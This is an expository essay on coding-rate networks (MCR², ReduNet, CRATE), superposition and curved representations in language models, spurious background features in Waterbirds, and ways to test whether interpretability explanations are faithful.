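Language models probably have a much greater shortage of dimensions, because they represent so many properties of text, which researchers in this area call features. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", whose vector could be the sum of directions for France, capital cities and art. If a model has fewer features than dimensions, each feature can have its own perpendicular direction and none interferes with another. Researchers generally believe that language models have far more features than dimensions.

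Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store the extra properties in overlapping directions. For example, a plane can hold three properties along directions 120 degrees apart. The reading for each property is the dot product of the stored vector and that property's direction, or zero if the product is negative. If only the first property is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both are too weak. If all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when few properties occur at once.

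Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how much room this saves. They consider m possible properties, at most k of which are present in any input. If each property has to be readable with a single weighted sum, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and they prove that no arrangement can do much better. Their construction uses directions so close to perpendicular that the interference from k properties stays below a chosen error. Each doubling of m adds only a fixed number of dimensions, so the number of properties can grow exponentially with the width, but doubling k quadruples the required width.

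Superposition therefore conflicts with exactly orthogonal subspaces, but not with nearly orthogonal ones if only a few are active at a time. It also differs from MCR² in that the vector for "Paris" combines several properties, whereas MCR² places each feature vector in the subspace of a single class. Sparse rate reduction is closer to superposition, since every token has coordinates in all the subspaces. In the small networks that Hu and colleagues studied, CRATE had six 64-dimensional subspaces, which exactly fill the 384 dimensions available. These subspaces can be orthogonal to one another even if each contains hundreds of overlapping directions. The original CRATE's sparse code imposes a tighter limit, because it has only as many entries as the token vector has and so can't give each property its own entry.

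Directions also don't have to be close to perpendicular for people to read them. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that stores a property from the direction used to read it, called a probe. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse. To keep properties separate, each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other properties. So even if two stored properties overlap, a reader or the next layer won't necessarily confuse them.

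### Subspaces and curves in language models

The most favourable evidence for orthogonal subspaces in an ordinary language model comes from Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They argue that properties that never occur together can safely overlap. The previous word can't be both "the" and "a", for example, so the two can share a small subspace. Properties from different groups do occur together, so training favours keeping the groups orthogonal. In a toy network with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 properties, each group ended up in its own five dimensions, orthogonal to the other group's.

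To find such subspaces in GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn rotated the model's activation vectors and divided the new coordinates into blocks. They adjusted the rotation until each vector had a close neighbour within every block. They then tested the blocks on information whose path through the model was known from earlier work, such as the identity of the previous word. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from another input and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few blocks. On a scale from 0 (all blocks matter equally) to 1 (only one block matters), the average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best of their five baselines. This is good evidence that the model keeps some kinds of information in separate subspaces. But the method considers only perpendicular blocks, so it can't show that the model's own subspaces are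 perpendicular.

Activations in larger models look more crowded. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. This is close to the mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians that CRATE is meant to produce. Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the model's output better than using the directions of sparse autoencoders. However, 32,000 ten-dimensional regions would need 320,000 dimensions to be mutually perpendicular, and Llama's vectors have 4,096. The researchers chose ten for practical reasons, so it doesn't measure how many directions each region varies in.

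The centres of such regions matter too. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods of locating concepts such as animals and countries in four language models. They sampled points from each recovered region, moved the model's activations towards them, and checked the resulting text. Flat regions centred away from the origin worked more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, mostly because of the centre. In the coding-rate account, all subspaces pass through the origin, so a centre is treated only as one more direction. Even the best methods did not consistently outperform a written prompt.

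Some properties do lie along a single direction. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studied the sound information that models need for choices such as "a" or "an". After one direction was removed from the word vectors of three models, a new classifier could detect this information no better than chance.

Other concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface, with similar meanings close together. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

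The coding rate misses the most interpretable part of this geometry, the order of the days. It can reflect that the days occupy a plane, but it would not change if Tuesday and Saturday swapped places on an evenly spaced circle. It can also overstate how much a property varies. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that counts characters to decide where to break a line. The count is a single number, but the model represents it along a curve that winds through several dimensions, which keeps different counts distinguishable. The coding rate would reflect those several dimensions rather than the single quantity they represent.

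### Coding rate as a regulariser

Coding rate can also be useful in an ordinary network even if it doesn't fully describe the network's geometry. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to simplify DINO, a method in which a student network and a teacher network learn to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image. The easiest way to do this would be to give every image the same output, which would make the features useless. DINO prevents this with several extra components, including a final layer with up to 65,536 outputs, and needs careful tuning.

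Their version, SimDINO, replaces these components with a single term. For a student feature z and a teacher feature z′, its loss is

½‖z − z′‖² − γ R,

where R is the coding rate of the student features' covariance and γ sets its weight. The first part pulls crops of the same image together, and the second spreads the features out. Only the expansion half of MCR² remains.

| Network (100 epochs on ImageNet) | Original, linear classifier | Simplified, linear classifier |
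|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-Base | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| DINO, ViT-Large | Training diverged | 77.4% |
| DINOv2, ViT-Base | 77.2% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2, ViT-Large | 82.0% | 82.4% |

Wu and colleagues claim that their method makes training simpler and more stable and improves performance, and their results support these claims. They don't claim that the features are more interpretable, and the design gives little reason to expect that. The coding rate is applied to 256-dimensional outputs, which have too few dimensions for 1,000 classes to be perpendicular to each other. The accuracies in the table come from the main network's features, before the extra layers that produce those outputs.

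### From CRATE to AI safety

*Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that CRATE could matter for AI safety. If a trained network carries out a known optimisation, people could reason mathematically about its behaviour and perhaps prove some of the premises that safety depends on. If its features are also sparse, nearly perpendicular and lined up with the axes, methods for reading or editing a model's internal state should work better. The post suggests that ordinary transformers may approximate the same process, which would extend these benefits to existing models.

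The main difficulty is inferring behaviour from the objective. Sparse rate reduction describes how tokens are arranged inside the network, but what the model writes depends on the learned matrices, which training adjusts to predict text. A model that answers honestly and one that deceives its users could compress their tokens equally well, so a proof that every layer optimises the objective would not distinguish them.

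The suggestion about ordinary transformers also conflicts with the ViT measurements in the paper that the post discusses, though those measurements are uncertain. The post's author notes in a footnote that it is unclear how perpendicular, axis-aligned subspaces fit with language models that represent many more properties than they have dimensions. The author expects the answer to depend on how close to perpendicular the subspaces are, which agrees with the later results on superposition.

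In the comments, one reader welcomed the published code and the competitive image results but found few concrete examples of interpretability besides attention maps. Commenters also noted that most of the interpretability results concerned images, and that the largest language models were only about the size of BERT and GPT-2. One commenter suggested that a good test would need a model with at least 7 billion parameters.

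Even at the smaller size, CRATE was well behind on language. Yu and colleagues report a loss of about 3.37 for their CRATE version of GPT-2, compared with 2.85 for an open implementation of the original, which trained for the same number of steps but with larger batches. The original therefore typically assigned the correct next token about 1.7 times the probability that CRATE did. Bai and Ma's later study of neurons tested the interpretability claim more directly, but also used small models.

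## Whether the geometry explains how an input is classified

People who rely on a classifier usually want to know why it gave a particular input its label. For a network built on coding rates, a full answer must explain how the feature vector determines the label, how each layer changes the vectors it receives, and which properties of the input put its feature vector in one subspace rather than another.

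The nearest-subspace rule explains exactly how the features determine the label, including what change to the feature vector would have produced a different label. The geometry also describes the layers of ReduNet well, but it describes those of CRATE less well, because CRATE's attention step may raise the coding rate it is meant to lower.

The geometry of the classes can't show which properties of the input matter. ΔR depends on the features only through the average products of their entries within each class, so two encoders with the same averages get the same score, as Zhou and colleagues prove. Suppose one encoder uses the bird in a photograph and another uses the background, but their vectors match on every training image. Any measurement that uses only the features and labels, including angles, ranks and principal components, is then the same for both. One has to look at the inputs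 to find out which encoder a network contains.

### Two encoders with the same two codes

In the earlier example of ducks and lawns, every training photograph of a waterbird showed water. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues also analysed the more realistic case in which some photographs break this pattern.

In their model, the two labels are equally common and each input has two binary values. One value, which we can think of as the bird, is stable and always equals the label. The other, the background, is spurious and differs from the label with probability δ, which can vary between environments such as the training data and later use. The stable encoder maps a landbird to the vector (1, 0) and a waterbird to (0, 1). The spurious encoder produces the same two vectors from the background. The classifier outputs "waterbird" if the second entry is larger.

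The table shows what happens if the background is misleading 1% of the time in training and 99% of the time afterwards.

| Bird | Background | Share in training | Share after reversal | Label with stable encoder | Label with spurious encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 49.5% | 0.5% | Landbird | Landbird |
| Landbird | Water | 0.5% | 49.5% | Landbird | Waterbird |
| Waterbird | Land | 0.5% | 49.5% | Waterbird | Landbird |
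| Waterbird | Water | 49.5% | 0.5% | Waterbird | Waterbird |

With d/ε² = 4, as in the earlier examples in a plane, the stable encoder reaches the maximum rate reduction of 0.294 nats. The spurious encoder spreads the features as a whole just as widely, so the expansion term is the same. But each class has a mean squared extent of 0.99 along one direction and 0.01 along the other, which raises the within-class rate from 0.805 to 0.820. The spurious encoder's rate reduction is therefore 0.278 nats, or 95% of the maximum.

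After the reversal, the classes swap places. Each still lies almost entirely along one direction, and the directions are still perpendicular, so ΔR is unchanged. The spurious encoder's error rises from 1% to 99%, but its features still separate the birds well, and a classifier fitted to the new data would again have an error of 1%.

Writing a for d/ε², the spurious encoder falls short of the maximum by

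½ log(1 + a²δ(1 − δ)/(1 + a)).

For any fixed precision, this gap approaches zero as exceptions become rarer, while the error after reversal approaches 100%. With one exception in a thousand, the gap is 0.0016 nats and the error is 99.9%. When Zhou and colleagues increased their simulated samples from 1,000 to 1,000,000 per environment, the estimates became more precise, but the error stayed at about 99.9%. These simulations used the two encoders as given and didn't train any networks.

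Each exception lowers the objective more when the precision ε is finer. At ε = 0.1, the value in most ReduNet experiments, the spurious encoder with 1% exceptions reaches only 72% of the maximum. However, in the model the stable value is perfectly readable, whereas a bird may be harder for a real network to recognise than a lake. Suppose the best bird detector the network can learn is wrong 5% of the time. With d/ε² = 4 again, the formula gives that detector 0.223 nats and the background 0.278, so the objective would favour the background.

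### Why a shared optimum doesn't help

One established way to address spurious features is to train on several environments and look for what stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in error between environments.

Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to coding rates. They let a linear operator rearrange the features, as long as every vector keeps unit length, and require the same operator to maximise ΔR in every training environment. A spurious encoder might be expected to fail this requirement, because its background cue is more reliable in some environments than in others.

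It passes because an operator can change ΔR for two codes only by changing the angle between them. The next table gives ΔR for the spurious encoder, with d/ε² = 4.

| Angle between the codes | Background wrong 1% of the time | 2% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 degrees | 0.223 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| 90 degrees | 0.278 | 0.263 | 0.278 |

The best angle is 90 degrees in every environment, including the reversed one. (If the background is wrong exactly half the time, every angle scores zero.) The codes are already at 90 degrees, so leaving them unchanged is optimal everywhere. The requirement ensures that the codes are arranged the same way in every environment, but not that each code goes with the same label.

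This result covers only one way of adding invariance to MCR², and the original IRM condition is stricter. If the background suggests the wrong label 1% of the time in one environment and 2% in another, the best probabilistic classifier gives the label that matches the background odds of 99 to 1 in the first and 49 to 1 in the second. No single classifier is optimal in both environments, so a version of IRM based on cross-entropy could detect the problem here. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix and don't rule out other uses of invariance.

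They also prove that if the distribution of features within each class hardly changes between environments, the error of a fixed classifier can't change much either. Checking this condition takes labelled examples from the new environment, and with those one could measure the error directly.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Zhou and colleagues also looked for this failure in a network trained on Waterbirds, a collection of images that show a landbird or a waterbird over a land or water background. In the training images, about 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. The network was a ResNet-18 with 128 outputs, trained from random weights to maximise ΔR with ε² = 1. They fitted a linear classifier to its features and tested it on birds with the wrong background.

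| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over water | 2,255 | 57.07% |
| Waterbirds over land | 642 | 10.90% |
| Both groups | 2,897 | 46.84% |

The network labelled 43% of the landbirds over water as waterbirds, but only 11% of the waterbirds over land. If the bird influenced the label more than the background did, the second share would be larger. This is good evidence that this network relies mainly on the background.

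Zhou and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about MCR² in general because they used one random seed and didn't train a network with cross-entropy for comparison. They also don't report the accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds or how close ΔR came to its maximum.

The two-code model also does not fully explain the result. Suppose the two kinds of bird were equally common and each occupied a single line. With 5% exceptions and this experiment's settings, an encoder that used only the background would then score only 44% as high as one that used the bird. The network may have ended far from the optimum. It may also have memorised the exceptions, which would raise ΔR on the training images without helping on new ones.

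To see what the network responds to, Zhou and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would change the feature vector. The maps for one training image per class show more sensitivity to parts of the background than to much of the bird. But they cover changes in any of the vector's 128 entries, including changes that don't affect the label, so the maps alone can't establish why the network assigned a label.

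The maps are also a post-hoc explanation, which Zhou and colleagues needed because the class geometry did not show what the features represented. Yu and colleagues, who designed CRATE, similarly use what they call "post hoc interpretability" in their long paper to evaluate how readable the network's representations are.

### What follows for interpretability

One defense of MCR² is that the spurious encoder in the model with exceptions isn't optimal. Zhou and colleagues prove that if all four combinations of bird and background occur in training, any encoder that exactly maximizes the objective puts all landbirds on one line and all waterbirds on a perpendicular one. The best classifier for these features makes no errors after the reversal. However, the background can still determine which end of its line a bird is on, so a linear classifier may fail where a nearest-subspace rule succeeds.

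This defence works because the model has only four possible inputs, and the encoder learned to place all of them correctly during training. New photographs are never exact copies of old ones, so an exact maximum on the training set doesn't determine where the encoder will place them. Even in the model, if there is more than one stable property, the result doesn't show which of them the encoder uses. If beaks and feet both indicate the kind of bird perfectly, an encoder that uses only beaks and one that uses only feet both reach the maximum.

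Cross-entropy has the same weakness. If the background indicates the wrong class 1% of the time, a classifier that uses only the background can reach a loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Zhou and colleagues accept that many learning methods struggle to tell stable properties from spurious ones, so their result doesn't show that MCR² is worse than ordinary training. But it weakens Yu and colleagues' 2020 criticism of cross-entropy, because MCR² also leaves it unclear whether features capture what makes meaningful classification possible.

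An explanation of a network can also be faithful when the network has a high error in a new environment. "The label follows the background" is a faithful explanation of the spurious encoder, and it correctly predicts both the 1% error and the 99% error. Conversely, people can wrongly explain the answers of a network that is right in every environment.

The two encoders need different explanations even though their geometry is nearly the same, or exactly the same if the training data contains no exceptions. A ΔR close to its maximum and nearly perpendicular classes therefore don't establish that the network classifies by the bird. This doesn't mean that the subspace account of the last step is wrong, or that most networks trained on MCR² rely on backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues say their analysis doesn't determine which encoder gradient descent would produce.

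### Changing the features and predicting the label

Researchers now usually test whether an explanation is faithful by intervening on the network. In activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace part of its internal state with the value from another input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, sets the standard that changing a variable in the explanation must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The best methods in its comparison learned a subspace from examples of the concept. The features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, so features designed to be readable don't necessarily match the variables that a model uses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods for locating concepts improved substantially on the earlier results in a follow-up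 competition.

A similar test for class subspaces would be to remove part of a feature vector and predict the new label. In the earlier example, dog features lie on the floor of a room, cat features lie along a vertical edge, and a new image has the feature (0.6, 0.64, 0.48).

| Entries set to zero | Squared distance to dogs | Squared distance to cats | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.77 | Dog |
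| First | 0.23 | 0.41 | Dog |
| Second | 0.23 | 0.36 | Dog |
| First and second | 0.23 | 0 | Cat |

These predictions can't fail if the nearest-subspace rule also assigns the label, because the explanation and the classifier are the same formula. The test is informative when a different classifier assigns the label, such as the linear classifiers in CRATE and in the Waterbirds experiment. Suppose cats have the feature (1, 0), dogs have (0, 1), and a linear classifier outputs "dog" if the second entry is larger and "cat" if the first is. Reversing a dog's feature to (0, −1) leaves it in the dog subspace, so the nearest-subspace rule predicts "dog", but the linear classifier outputs "cat".

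The size of an effect can also mislead. In the room example, the image is closer to the dogs by a margin of 0.54. Removing its floor part reduces this margin by 0.77, while removing the whole vector reduces it by 0.54. The part has a larger effect than the whole because removing the upright entry increases the margin by 0.23.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is a general problem when researchers swap parts of a language model's state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In one small model, swapping a single learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. Most of these excesses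 disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input rather than to produce ever larger effects. They recommend always reporting the effect of the whole-state swap for comparison.

An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), describes how a swap can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. If a direction combines a component that doesn't influence the output with one that is normally inactive, swapping along it can activate the inactive component. Class subspaces that come from principal components are less exposed to the problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, because principal components aren't chosen to have a large effect on the output. The comparison with the whole vector would still be useful, and it takes only one more run per image.

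Such tests also need a stated scope. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines the quantity to measure as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions. If each component has a 10% chance of being swapped, a high score supports a weaker claim than if the chance is 50%. By Asiaee's formula, 738 randomly chosen swaps are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often the explanation's prediction is right. A researcher has to fix that number in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good overstates its certainty. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that remain valid under repeated checking.

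### Changing the input

Testing whether the network uses the bird or the background requires changing the photograph, because swaps inside the feature space happen after the encoder has processed the image. One could place the same bird over land and over water and record how often the predicted label changes, then change the bird and keep the background. The Waterbirds groups come close to this, but they contain different birds over different backgrounds, so Zhou and colleagues can only compare averages.

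An explanation of how a model classifies inputs must agree with the model on changed inputs as well as unchanged ones. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of whether language models rely on their own intermediate steps, measures how often a model's answer fits those steps before an intervention and how often it fits them both before and after. A large drop from the first rate to the second means the model reached its answer by a shortcut. In the two-encoder model, the explanation "it classifies by the bird" agrees with the spurious encoder on 99% of training inputs. But if the background behind every bird is switched, the explanation never matches the encoder's output both before and after the switch.

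A researcher also has to decide how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues divide a test of faithfulness into the comparisons it makes, the rule for judging each one, and the way it combines the judgements. They argue that the intended use has to justify all of these choices. For example, averaging over all mismatched Waterbirds images gives 46.84% accuracy, which obscures the 10.90% accuracy for waterbirds over land. The lower figure would matter most to someone looking for waterbirds away from water.

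### Forecasting the network's mistakes

Researchers also test explanations for simulatability, meaning whether an explanation helps people predict what a network will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, and predict the output for a changed input.

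The counterfactual version would suit coding-rate networks well. Readers could see a photograph of a duck on a lake, the network's label, the distances to both class subspaces and the training images with the most similar features. They would then predict the label for the same duck on a lawn and, as in the earlier example, may well guess wrong.

The study would need a comparison group that sees the photograph and the label but not the geometry. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design, in which people and language models predict a system's behaviour with and without its explanations. The study would also have to score predictions of mistakes separately. The nearest-subspace classifier was right 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, so someone who always named the object in the picture would predict its output equally often without knowing anything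 about the network.

Replacing the human readers with a language model would make the study cheaper but harder to interpret. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that language models can answer without using the explanation, and a model that recognises ducks could answer from the photograph alone. Accurate predictions also don't require an explanation, and *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) proposes training a separate model to predict a system's behaviour directly. So the improvement in accuracy over the comparison group is more informative than the accuracy alone.

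### Tests on coding-rate networks

No one appears to have published an experiment that swaps class-subspace components in a network trained on MCR², in ReduNet or in CRATE and compares the new labels with predictions made in advance. It also appears that no one has asked people to forecast such a network's errors from its geometry.

The closest work on CRATE is that of Bai and Ma, who switched on a few neurons by hand but reported no success rate.

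The closed-loop experiments with celebrity faces also changed features directly. They show that the features contain information about hats and glasses, but not that a classifier uses it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction for written descriptions of a language model's internal state. If a second network can reconstruct the state from the description, the description preserves information about the state. This does not show that the state plays the role the description gives it, which requires an intervention to test.

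*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses and then removing heads to test them. This method would suit CRATE's attention heads. If the head that highlights animals' legs helps CRATE classify animals, removing it should cause more mistakes on animals that differ mainly in their legs, and hardly any more on cars or buildings. Yu and colleagues displayed this head's maps but did not report removing it.
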